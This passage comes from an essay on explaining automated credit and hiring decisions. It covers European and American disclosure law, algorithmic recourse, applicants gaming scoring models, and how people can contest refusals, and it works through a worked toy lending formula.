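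The appeal court in Dresden had sided with the claimants. SCHUFA won all four appeals at the Federal Court, which set aside everything Dresden had decided against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. But the written reasons are much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). If a score really decided whether a business would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It can't refuse simply by calling the method a business secret. Dresden now has to examine each score separately, and the claimants have to reword two requests that the judges found too vague.

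The judges also named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. Under the new rule, as the lawyer Hubrig (2026) describes it in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, courts will presume that a SCHUFA score caused a refusal if the refusal came shortly after SCHUFA sent the score. Applicants no longer need a bank's internal memos to prove the connection.

Hubrig nevertheless thinks the judgments set a dangerous course, because people who merely want to know how SCHUFA weighs their data get no explanation until they have been refused a loan or a flat because of their score. Rijo reports that the judges, in their written reasons, also questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA used to calculate only for consumers' own information. There is a case for excluding it, since Article 15(1)(h) is about decisions and nobody makes a decision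 using a number that only the consumer sees. But excluding it makes it harder for consumers to plan. The man in the vzbv complaints who felt wronged by a score of 695 would probably have to apply for something and be turned down before he could insist on a fuller explanation. SCHUFA now publishes the points behind its new score, but it could change that policy, and the judgments apply to other bureaus too.

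### Two notices for the refused applicant

Suppose the invented lender refuses its applicant online, without any employee looking at the file. Here is a notice that would probably fail the European standard:

> Unfortunately, your application did not reach the score we require. Our score takes account of your income, debts, payment history and employment, using a recognised statistical method. We cannot give further details of the calculation, which is a trade secret.

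It lists categories of data without the values, so the applicant can't see that the file contains a missed payment. It also doesn't describe how the lender combined the data, and its last sentence presents the lender as making a decision that belongs to an authority or a court. Adding the formula would fix only part of this. Some applicants could work through the simple toy formula, but the lender would still owe an explanation to those who can't.

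The next notice has a much better chance:

> We refused your loan because our computer program put your chance of repaying it at about 40%, and we lend at 50% or more. No employee took part in the decision. The program used four facts about you: a monthly income of 2,400 euros, debt payments of 30% of your income, one missed payment, and four years in your present job. Income and years in a job raise the result, while debts and missed payments lower it. We based the weight of each on whether past customers with similar records repaid their loans. We would have approved the loan if you had either missed no payments or earned 3,200 euros a month, with everything else the same. You can tell us if any of these facts is wrong, give us your view, contest the decision, and ask an employee to reconsider it.

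An applicant who has never missed a payment would spot the error at once. One who did miss a payment learns some of the changes that would have altered the result, but not all of them. The notice doesn't show how the lender treats people with other records, and it includes hardly any justification of the rules. The applicant also can't tell whether past customers were a fair sample, and has to take the lender's word that the program works as described. CK had this last problem with her bureau. The expert's list of other people's scores would have helped with it, but would have reduced those people's privacy somewhat.

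### American adverse-action notices

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before most of them used machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down a consumer must send an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This duty applies whether a program, a loan officer or both made the decision, so an American applicant doesn't need to prove that a score was decisive, a requirement that was an obstacle in many German claims.

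Under American law, the lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But a reason can be as short as "length of employment" or "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", two phrases from the official sample form. The official commentary on the regulation says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must say so, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

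Under the commentary, a lender can also pick the principal reasons from a score by finding the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with the average of all applicants, or with the average of those who only just passed. The lender could lawfully use either comparison, and as with Shapley values, the choice can change the main reason. Compared with the average applicant, the main reason for this refusal is the missed payment. Suppose the people who only just passed earn 3,400 euros on average, spend 30% of it on debts, have missed 0.75 payments and have been in their jobs for three years. Compared with them, the applicant loses 0.5 points on income and 0.2 on the missed payment, so income becomes the main reason.

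If the lender used a report from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds a second set of duties. The lender must name the bureau, disclose the score it used and the main factors behind that score, and tell the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report and to dispute its contents. It must also say that the bureau did not make the decision and can't explain it. The CJEU took almost the opposite approach in the SCHUFA case, making the bureau responsible for explaining. The American notice is more practical for someone whose file wrongly includes a stranger's missed payment, because it arrives without a request and identifies the bureau that holds the file. However, it reveals very little about how the lender weighs income against debt.

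### Europe's newer rules in December 2026

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision seriously affects someone in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The decision need not be fully automated, so the right would still apply if a loan officer signed every refusal. The Act does not cover software that only applies rules written by people, such as a benefits agency's program, although the GDPR can. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right.

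Applicants can't safely count on Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it has arguably applied since August 2026, when the Act generally began to apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so a lender could reasonably argue that it can wait to comply.

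The amendment changes only the AI Act, but in November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This would help lenders justify automated refusals. As of 26 November 2026, the proposal had not replaced the existing text, which German regulators were still applying.

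They did so in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), a joint resolution on Germany's new scoring law. The law took effect on 20 November and authorises certain automated decisions based on scores, using the GDPR's exception for national legislation. It also restricts the data that scores may use. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026) lists age, gender, name, account transactions and address data among the exclusions. The Vienna expert's list of the data behind CK's score included her date of birth, address and sex. A rule like this deals with justification directly, since nobody has to explain to an applicant why their address should count if the law forbids using it. The regulators want organisations to take the same restrictions into account when a score doesn't lead to an automated decision.

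New consumer credit law took effect in Germany on the same day. It also covers small loans and "buy now, pay later" offers, according to Verbraucherzentrale NRW's *Neues Kreditrecht ab 20. November 2026*. The EU directive behind it, adopted in 2023, gives borrowers a right that fits the refused applicant better than Article 15 or Article 86. If a credit check involves any automated processing of personal data, the borrower can ask the lender for a human review and a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. The lender has to answer even if the score came from a bureau. Courts will presumably have to work out how much a bank can explain about a score it bought.

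### Complying without informing anyone

All these duties leave organisations room to comply on paper while telling people almost nothing. An American lender can tick "length of employment" as a reason for refusal and explain no further. A European lender can choose whichever true counterfactual is least awkward for it. It can also have an employee approve each refusal and then argue that no decision was solely automated. Hubrig describes how, for decades, German banks referred rejected customers to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA referred them back because it had only supplied a probability, so customers received answers that were correct but incomplete.

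The European rulings partly answer this objection. The CJEU requires an explanation to help the person contest the decision, so a notice that doesn't do this is inadequate even if it is accurate. The explanation must also describe the procedure that the organisation actually applied. "Equal weighting" meets neither requirement. Under the SCHUFA ruling, a bureau can't avoid responsibility by pointing to a bank that follows its scores, and under the lightning-and-thunder presumption, a bank's silence no longer defeats the claim. Even a notice with little detail commits the organisation to a reason that somebody can check. If a lender tells one applicant that an income of 3,200 euros would have been enough, then refuses another with that income and an otherwise identical record, it needs to explain why.

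But this answer depends on somebody enforcing the standard, and enforcement has so far been very slow. CK won in Austria in 2019 and was still waiting for her explanation when the CJEU ruled in February 2025. The German claimants got their letters in 2023, and in October 2026 they were sent back to Dresden to start again. Few people would spend years in court over a phone contract, so a bureau that sends everybody a useless explanation may have to improve only a handful.

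Data protection authorities could do more, because they don't need to wait for someone to sue. The GDPR lets them demand all the information they need from an organisation, including the formula. They could then run a thousand refused applications through it to check whether the notices were true. But CK had the Austrian authority's support from the beginning. It ordered the bureau to explain, the bureau went to court and lost, and the city office still decided that she had been told enough.

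## Recourse, or how to get a different decision next time

A refused applicant who finds no mistake in the decision will usually want to know what to change before applying again. Recourse assumes that the lender had the right data and applied an acceptable rule, and that the same rule will still be in force when the applicant returns. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as the ability to get a desired outcome "from a fixed model", which makes the last assumption explicit.

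Applicants may not know whether the lender's data about them were right until they see what the lender wants them to change. *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020) therefore suggests a notice that lists the conditions for approval. Applicants who already meet those conditions would get instructions to appeal, and everyone else would get a deadline for making the changes.

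### Recourse as a condition of planning

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that recourse matters morally because people make plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a well-paid job, and the job to support a family. If the loan is refused, the whole plan is upset. People who can't expect to get past such refusals have little reason to make long plans, so recourse matters even to people who have never been refused a loan.

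Recourse matters most to people with nothing to fall back on. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a study of New Jersey drivers who had lost their licences, often for reasons unrelated to safety. Of these drivers, 42% lost their jobs, and 45% of those who did could not find another. For readers who care more about dignity than about consequences, they also argue that respecting people as capable of directing their own lives includes telling them what it would take for a rule to give a different result.

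One objection is that recourse gives more work to people who are already short of time and money, and lets others blame them if they fail. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that recourse already exists but is unequally distributed, since the wealthy can pay a lawyer to get a parking ticket dismissed. That is a good reason to make recourse available to more people. But the moral case shows only that people need a dependable route to a better decision, which a letter listing changes may not provide.

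### The cheapest change that flips the decision

Ustun and colleagues turned recourse into a problem that a computer can solve. Let x be the applicant's present features, a the changes to them, and f the lender's rule. The program has to

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approve and a ∈ A(x)

where A(x) is the set of changes that this person could actually make. Age can only go up, for example, and nobody can lose a doctorate or hold half a credit card. The invented lender's applicant can't undo a payment they really missed, so A(x) excludes that change even though it would flip the decision. A raise, a lower debt ratio or more years in the job could still get them approved.

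Ustun and colleagues compare such different changes by measuring how far each would move the applicant within the population. Suppose raising income from 2,400 to 3,200 euros moves the applicant from the 35th percentile to the 60th, while cutting the debt ratio from 30% to 20% moves them from the 65th to the 30th. The program recommends the raise because it is a move of 25 percentile points rather than 35. This treats every percentile point as equally hard to move, unless an expert adjusts the measure.

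The program finds the easiest change, or proves that none exists, in less than a tenth of a second. Ustun and colleagues used it to check credit models trained on the records of 30,000 credit card customers. Making the models use fewer features hardly affected their accuracy, but it left some customers with no possible change that would get them approved. This was because of a feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. Recording only recent defaults would give these people a way to get approved.

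All the models were weighted sums, so a customer could have read every weight and still had no recourse. A lender that looks only at accuracy may not notice the lack of recourse.

Recourse can also be mathematically possible but unrealistic. If the applicant had missed five payments, z would be −3.6 and they would need an income of 9,600 euros. This counts as recourse because income has no upper limit. The percentile cost would at least show how unrealistic that income is.

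### What a new job does to the score

The lender's figure of 3,200 euros assumes that nothing else changes. But someone who wants a third more pay may have to change jobs, which would reduce their years in the job from four to zero:

z = 0.5 × 3.2 − 0.04 × 30 − 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = −0.4

The applicant has done what the letter said and has the same score as before. With a new job, they would need 4,000 euros.

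The applicant now pays 720 euros a month towards debts, which is 30% of their income. If their income rises while those payments stay the same, the debt ratio falls as a side effect, which improves the score further.

| What happens when income rises | Monthly income needed, euros |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | 3,200 |
| Same job, debt payments stay at 720 euros | about 2,840 |
| New job, debt ratio stays at 30% | 4,000 |
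| New job, debt payments stay at 720 euros | about 3,330 |

The lender's formula is the same in every row, so even knowing it perfectly would not tell the applicant which figure to aim for. The applicant also needs to know what effects their actions will have.

Causal recourse tries to include this knowledge. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) searches for the easiest action instead of the nearest set of acceptable features, and uses a causal model to predict what each action will do. In its example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance is at least $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. An ordinary counterfactual would be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000.

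Suppose, though, that people typically save 30% of their salary. For this applicant that would be $22,500, so they have $2,500 more than the pattern predicts. For a salary of $85,000, the method calculates the new balance as 30% of that salary plus the same $2,500, or $28,000. The total is now exactly $225,000, so a raise of $10,000 is enough.

Karimi and colleagues compared advice that accounts for causes with advice that ignores them, for 50 people whom a model had rejected in a German credit dataset. Advice that ignored causes required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. They had already proved that the best causal advice can't require more effort if the causal model is right, so the direction of this result was certain in advance. The size of the difference depends on equations they fitted to the data.

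Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known in practice. They also mention that a new job changes both income and length of employment, but leave such actions to later work. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) adds that a person's hidden circumstances may differ by the time they reapply. For example, the applicant who saved an extra $2,500 last year may not do so again. The paper's methods can estimate the effects of recourse from records of the same people before and after they acted, so a lender that kept such records could check whether its advice worked.

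### When the lender retrains the model

A counterfactual describes the model on the day of the refusal, but when an applicant follows it and reapplies, the lender will apply whatever model it uses then. Suppose the applicant gets a raise to 3,200 euros in their present job, and in the meantime the lender retrains its model on newer records. If the weight on income falls from 0.5 to 0.45, with everything else the same, their score is −0.16 and the lender refuses them again.

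*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), the first study of this problem, found that advice could fail after lenders updated their models with newer data, corrected data or data from other places. It also found that advice requiring smaller changes was more likely to fail. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced the first method for robust recourse, which adds a safety margin to the advice. With a margin wide enough to cover the lower weight, the applicant would need to earn about 3,560 euros.

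The largest recent test suggests that this margin makes recourse less equal between groups. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) split each of 39 datasets in half. They trained a model on the first half and generated advice for the people it rejected, then trained replacement models on the second half and counted how much of the advice still worked. Advice was most likely to keep working when it moved people towards profiles where favourable outcomes clearly predominate. Those are mostly the profiles of the majority, so in most of the datasets more durable advice came with a more unequal burden between groups.

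Ganesh and colleagues think the lender should share the work. Retraining usually produces many models that are about equally accurate, and the lender could choose one that honours its earlier advice. If a piece of advice has a probability p of surviving under a randomly chosen model, the probability that at least one of k such models honours it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 60% and three models to choose from, this is about 94%. But the formula covers one applicant at a time, and a lender has to use the same model for everybody. When Ganesh and colleagues chose the single model that kept the most advice valid, more of it remained valid than before, especially where about half had previously, but some people's advice still failed.

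None of this shows an applicant how many months the advice will stay valid. The 2026 experiments simulate a single update without modelling how much time passes. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) comes closer, with advice meant to stay valid for a period the adviser chooses. It also accounts for competition for limited places, where one applicant's improvement can make it harder for others to qualify. But its guarantees hold within a modelled setting, and a real lender may change its rules for reasons no model covers.

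A lender could promise to honor its advice. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano propose that advice should either stay valid indefinitely or carry an expiry date, and that anyone who follows it in time should get the benefit even if the rules have become stricter. If the rules have become more lenient, the new ones would apply. An applicant can plan around such a promise much more easily than around a probability. But the promise binds only the lender that makes it, while robust advice has a better chance of working with other lenders too. The lender would also sometimes have to approve people who are bad risks according to its new model, which it can afford only if its advice makes them more likely to repay.

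### Gaming and real improvement

Suppose the applicant borrows from a relative to pay off part of their registered debts. The debt ratio in the file falls to 20% and the lender approves the loan, but the applicant owes as much as before. Researchers call this gaming, because the action changes the prediction but not the outcome the model is meant to predict. Improvement changes that outcome, as when the applicant pays off the debt without borrowing elsewhere and has more money left each month.

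Gaming can hurt the person who does it. Ustun and colleagues warn that advice that gets someone approved without improving their ability to repay may lead them into a loan they can't afford. Gaming can also hurt people who follow the same advice honestly. If many applicants hide their debts, people with low debt ratios in the lender's new records will default more often than before. The retrained model will then give less weight to a low ratio, even for applicants who really paid off their debts.

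König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied how advice can stop working in this way because people follow it. Their example is a company that screens software engineers and finds that good ones tend to have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. People learn something by earning a degree, but they can fake GitHub activity with a simple tool. Once enough applicants do so, the retrained model may give GitHub activity no weight.

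They then compared types of advice on five artificial datasets and on real data about college grades. With the college data, the acceptance rate among people who had followed ordinary counterfactuals fell by nearly 80% after retraining. Causal recourse did just as badly, because it also aims only to change the prediction. Acceptance rates did not fall for people who followed the method from *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022), which is designed to make applicants better qualified. The experimenters had deliberately made gaming the model easier than improving, so the 80% figure shows how badly advice can fail but doesn't estimate how often it does.

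Even advice to improve is not completely safe. König and colleagues construct a case in which a company rejects only people who lack both a degree and drive. When the rejected applicants return with degrees, they are less qualified on average than earlier graduates, so the retrained model may reject graduates in general. Ruling this out would require the model to stop using signals such as GitHub activity, which might make it less accurate.

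König and colleagues advise decision makers to recommend only changes that make people better qualified. This advice is compatible with the CJEU's suggestion that a counterfactual might be enough to explain a decision. Someone checking their file needs to know how the present model treated them, and a true counterfactual can show this, but a lender shouldn't present it as a plan of action unless the change would also make the person better qualified.

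It can also be hard to say what counts as gaming. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give the example of an African-American job seeker who changes their name so that employers take their CV seriously. The name has nothing to do with how well they would do the job, so the change is gaming by the researchers' definition, but the screening is unfair. A decision maker needs to justify counting a feature at all before complaining that people manipulate it.

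### Who has to change the most

Two people with the same score may need very different amounts of effort to raise it. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35, then set both to approve 10% of people. Among young adults who had recourse, the median person would have had to move some feature by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the second. In another test, on 1,000 German borrowers, the size of the change needed differed between men and women with similar predicted risks, although the model didn't use gender.

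These figures still don't account for a given change being harder for some people than for others. An undocumented immigrant may be unable to open a savings account, and an American with a large student loan may never pay it down if the interest is high enough. A person may also be unable to combine changes that they could make separately. Someone who gives up work to study, for example, will struggle to pay off debts. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano want affected people and outside experts to help decide which changes are feasible, instead of leaving this to programmers.

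They also suggest a limit on how burdensome a recommended change can be. If even the least burdensome change exceeded that limit, the notice would still describe it but say that it is probably too onerous to pursue. This would spare people some of the blame for not attempting it. A lender or regulator could count how many applicants get this notice. If many do, wider reforms are probably needed, because individual effort can't be expected to solve the problem.

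## Contestability, or how to show that a decision was wrong

If an applicant is refused credit because their file contains a stranger's missed payment, they need to get the refusal reversed, and advice on qualifying next time is of little use. Many ethical guidelines on AI call for contestability, but Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) noted in *Conceptualising Contestability* that the guidelines don't explain what it is, what contesting a decision should involve, or how developers should build systems that allow it.

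### The narrow sense and the broad sense

Lawyers and designers have filled this gap differently. According to an article in Pursuit, a University of Melbourne magazine, guidance on the GDPR suggests an internal review after the decision, whereas in research on human-computer interaction, people shape decisions by interacting with the system.

Huang and Grote (2026) define contestability narrowly in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. They call a decision contestable when the person concerned has information that would support a demand to revoke it. How compelling the information must be depends on the demand. Evidence of a serious possibility of error is enough to trigger a review, but overturning the decision takes stronger evidence. For example, a refusal letter that mentions a missed payment the applicant doesn't recognise could justify a review, and bank records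 showing that every payment arrived on time could justify overturning the refusal. Huang and Grote adopt the lower standard, which requires only enough evidence for a review.

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) draws a much broader definition of contestability from a review of the literature. By this definition, a contestable system is open to human intervention throughout its life, starting with its design. Affected people would argue with developers about which data to use before anyone built the model. The invented lender's borrowers, for example, could object to counting years in a job before the formula had refused anybody. A second automated system, run by somebody else, might recheck decisions and send any mismatches to a person.

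In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020) also use "contestability" in a broad sense, but they write mainly about professionals who work with algorithms, such as lawyers whose software picks out relevant documents for a lawsuit. They want these lawyers to set the software's thresholds, question its results as they work and teach it what it has got wrong. They find explanations alone too passive, because users who disagree with the software have to take their disagreement elsewhere.

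Someone who applies for a loan never uses the lender's software, so a tool that lets loan officers correct the model helps the applicant only if an officer notices the mistake. The broad sense of contestability also gives no way to decide who is right in a dispute. A lender could consult borrowers, publish documentation and accept appeals without saying what evidence would oblige it to reverse a refusal.

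Contestability in the narrow sense requires such a standard of evidence, but it applies only after a refusal and to one person at a time, so the next applicant with the same problem has to start again. Huang and Grote accept this limit deliberately. In their view, whether a lender should use a model at all is a question of justification, which requires different information and usually experts to assess it.

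### Wrong about the person, or wrong about the data

The most exact account of the narrow sense is in Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They start from what the decision maker is trying to do. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but it has only an estimate to go on. This gives three decisions that may differ:

| Decision | The lender approves if |
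|---|---|
| Normatively correct | the applicant would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | at least 50% of people with the applicant's true features would repay |
| Actual | the model's estimate, based on the recorded features, is at least 50% |

The actual decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, meaning it misjudges the person. It is epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one, meaning it misjudges what the person's data warrant. "Normative" here refers only to the lender's own aim, whether or not that aim is good.

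Suppose the lender's model and records are perfect, and 100 people apply with the same record as the refused applicant. The lender refuses them all, although 40 would have repaid. Those 40 refusals are normatively wrong, but none is epistemically wrong, because nothing in the data distinguishes the 40 from the other 60. A lender accepts some of these mistakes when it chooses a threshold.

A refusal can also be epistemically wrong and normatively right. Without the stranger's missed payment, the applicant's chance of repaying is about 60%, so the data warrant a loan, but the applicant might still have defaulted. Nobody can know whether the applicant will default when the lender is deciding, so in practice people mostly have to argue about what the data warrant.

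### What an explanation can prove

Selbst and Barocas thought that people could find grounds to challenge a decision by comparing its explanation with their own sense of how things work. Freiesleben and colleagues examined this idea mathematically. Even under the most favorable assumption, that the person's intuition is correct, they found that the usual explanations show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case.

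Many people feel that a lender should treat very similar people alike. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a complex decision tree on the records of 1,000 German borrowers. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but a counterfactual showed that it would have approved a request for 1,382. If both requests deserve the same answer, the model must have got one of them wrong, but the counterfactual doesn't show which.

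The paper proves this with an invented example in which each applicant has a position on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to their true chance of repaying. The lender's model wrongly doubles this chance for applicants in the lower half of the scale. Someone at 0.20 gets an estimate of 40% and is refused, while someone at 0.26 gets 52% and receives a loan. The refused applicant can rightly complain that the lender should have treated them both alike, but it should have refused them both.

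Even a perfect model with a 50% threshold has to give different decisions to someone at 49.9% and someone at 50.1%. A counterfactual always compares people on opposite sides of the threshold, where the intuition that similar people should get similar decisions is least reliable.

LIME, which estimates how each feature affects the result near one applicant, proves even less. For the German borrower, LIME's estimates showed that asking for more money improved the chance of approval. If a larger loan should never help, and if LIME's summary is close enough to the model, some of the model's probabilities nearby must be wrong, but the decisions may still all be right. For example, in the upper half of the invented scale, the model's estimates fall as people's true chances rise. Someone at 0.60 gets an estimate of 80% and someone at 0.65 gets 70%, but both rightly get loans.

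Anchors are rules that nearly guarantee a given answer, and they can conflict with a person's beliefs about what is enough to justify a decision. An applicant may correctly believe that good savings are enough for a loan, then see an anchor under which the model refuses people regardless of their savings. If enough nearby cases have good savings and also meet the anchor's conditions, the model has misjudged some of them. The paper proves that this isn't enough to overturn a decision, but in its proof the belief covers only the nearby cases. If the belief is also correct for the applicant, the refusal is wrong. The applicant doesn't need the anchor to show this, because they already knew about their savings and the refusal.

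A model's error on a similar case is a weak reason to reverse a decision, since most models make some errors, but it can be a good reason to investigate. The tree in the German example was right about 68% of the time, and a lender that approved everyone in that data would have been right 70% of the time. The odd result about loan amounts was a symptom of a bad model, though it couldn't show that this particular refusal was wrong.

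### A mistake in the file

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe three kinds of evidence that can be enough to reverse a decision. The simplest is a wrong entry in the data. If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the applicant's z rises from −0.4 to +0.4 and the lender's own formula approves the loan. This argument assumes the formula is sound, but the lender can hardly deny that without casting doubt on all its other decisions.

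The correction also has to change the result. To find out whether it does, Freiesleben and colleagues want people to have what-if access, meaning that they can submit a limited number of altered versions of their file to the model. Here are four queries that the applicant might try:

| Correction to the file | New z | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment instead of one | +0.4 | Approve |
| Six years in the job instead of four | −0.2 | Refuse |
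| Debt ratio of 25% instead of 30% | −0.2 | Refuse |
| Six years in the job and a debt ratio of 25% | 0.0 | Approve |

Two mistakes that look harmless separately can together be enough to overturn the refusal. A clerk who checked each complaint separately would miss this.

Counterfactual explanations are a poor way to find such mistakes. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of a wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her the ratio she would have needed, she may notice that hers is already lower. If it tells her about some other feature, she learns nothing about the mistake. Errors in records are fairly random, so no method for choosing counterfactuals will reliably pick the one that exposes them. The bank could much more easily show Aisha her data and ask whether they are right.

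### When equally good models disagree

The next kind of evidence Freiesleben and colleagues describe is predictive multiplicity, in which equally justified models give different answers about the same person. Training can produce such models because it involves arbitrary choices, such as the random number used to start it.

Suppose the lender trains ten such models and four of them would approve the applicant. The multiplicity estimate is the smaller of the two shares:

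min(4/10, 6/10) = 0.4

The applicant's data warrant either approval or refusal. If approval is correct, the six models that refuse are wrong, and if refusal is correct, the four that approve are wrong. So at least 40% of the models misjudge this applicant. If the ten are typical of a larger set from which the lender picks its model at random, the lender has at least a 40% chance of picking one that decides this case wrongly.

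That figure describes the risk before the lender picks a model. It is not the applicant's chance of repaying, nor does it mean that this refusal has at least a 40% chance of being wrong. The lender is using one of the six models that refuse, and if the data warrant refusal, all six are right. The estimate is always the smaller share, so it can't exceed 50% and can't by itself show that a refusal is more likely wrong than right. An estimate of zero doesn't prove the lender right either, since ten models trained on the same misleading records may all make the same mistake.

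The bound also assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to prefer its own model to the others. Whoever assembles the ten models must draw them at random and without looking at the applicant's case, since a lender could otherwise collect ten that refuse the applicant. With only ten models, the estimate is also too low on average, though a single sample can come out too high. If exactly half of all such models would approve the applicant, samples of ten would give an average estimate of about 0.38.

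Freiesleben and colleagues list multiplicity among the kinds of evidence that can warrant a reversal. By Huang and Grote's standards, it looks more like a reason to review a decision than to reverse it. A split of six to four shows that the lender's confidence in the refusal was unjustified. A lender could sensibly pass every such case to a person, but that person would need something besides the split to decide it.

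### Evidence the model never considered

The missing information may be a fact the model has no field for. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence, and give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and handwritten notes. Challenging the assessor's form in the first section, which recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, required evidence of this kind. Our loan applicant might have large savings, which the lender's formula ignores.

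The formula has no weight for savings, but the threshold determines how strong this evidence would have to be. At a 40% chance of repaying, the odds are 40 to 60. If such savings are one and a half times as common among people who repay as among defaulters with the same record, the odds become even and the lender should approve. The applicant is unlikely to have that statistic, and the lender may not have it either. Freiesleben and colleagues expect that in practice the two sides will have to negotiate.

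They base the duty to listen on an old principle that people should form beliefs using all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that ideal predictions based on more evidence never lead to more wrong decisions on average. This holds for a lender with a threshold of 50%, but it can fail at other thresholds. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and approves a group of 100 people, 82 of whom will repay, so it makes 18 mistakes. New evidence then divides the group into two equal halves, one with an 88% chance of repayment and the other with 76%. The lender now refuses the second half and makes 44 mistakes, because it turns away 38 people who would have repaid. A threshold of 80% implies that a default is four times as bad as losing a good customer, and with that weighting the total falls from 72 to 62. The new evidence therefore leaves the lender better off, even though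 many more people have a legitimate complaint.

Applicants will also tend to submit only evidence that favours them. A lender that takes the principle seriously would have to ask about unfavourable facts too, which some applicants might regret.

An explanation can help people work out what evidence they need to contest a decision. Huang and Grote describe Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as being at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns from a counterfactual explanation that he would not have got this rating if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the model's pattern makes sense in general. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which assumption to challenge, although it doesn't prove the model wrong. But he can use it only if he knows a good deal about iron.

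### Letting people choose the questions

Counterfactuals are most useful for exposing discrimination. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job seeker with bipolar disorder whose case led to a lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. It would have helped him to know that a better test score would have got him an interview. He would also have had to show that his illness caused the low score and that it had little bearing on the job. He had reports from earlier employers to support the second point. By contrast, someone who learns that they would have got an interview if they were white may need no further evidence that the decision was wrong.

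This is compatible with the result that counterfactuals show only nearby errors. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether the lender predicted well by its own standards. The objection to a model that uses race is that it shouldn't use race at all, even if it predicts very well.

However, a decision maker that chooses which counterfactual to report can hide the problem. Huang and Grote give the example of Kenji, a job applicant who would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change may report only the year of experience. This is useful for recourse, since Kenji can gain experience but can't change his race, but to contest the decision he needs to know that he would have been hired if he were white. Checking one feature at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if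 only her race or only her gender were different, but accept a white man with the same record. With five yes-or-no features that the employer shouldn't use, there are 31 combinations of changes to check.

Huang and Grote therefore propose that people choose their own counterfactuals and test a limited number of them on the model. Behm could test whether a different personality score or race would have changed the decision, without being told that a doctorate would have helped. Many people wouldn't know what to test, just as a patient with a headache may not know which of their habits matters. So Huang and Grote also want case workers who know the law, the field and the model to help people choose.

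*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) develops a similar proposal in more detail. Someone who received an adverse decision would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model that made it. They could submit up to 50 altered applications, of which 10 to 15 would be standard checks for protected characteristics such as age.

Stewart's example is Maria, who is 58 and gets a score of 0.42 from a hiring system that requires 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, and changing her name instead raises it to 0.58. The graduation year result would be a ground for appeal because it crosses the threshold. A change that moved her ranking by more than 15 percentile points would also be enough, even if the system still rejected her. Stewart treats these limits as adjustable.

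A successful query wouldn't automatically get Maria the job. The employer would have to justify the difference, and might argue that recent training matters for the work. Saying that a manager had made the final choice wouldn't be enough. If the score influenced the manager, the employer would have to explain why the score was so sensitive to a date. If the score had no influence, Stewart asks why the employer uses the system at all.

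### Contesting the rules themselves

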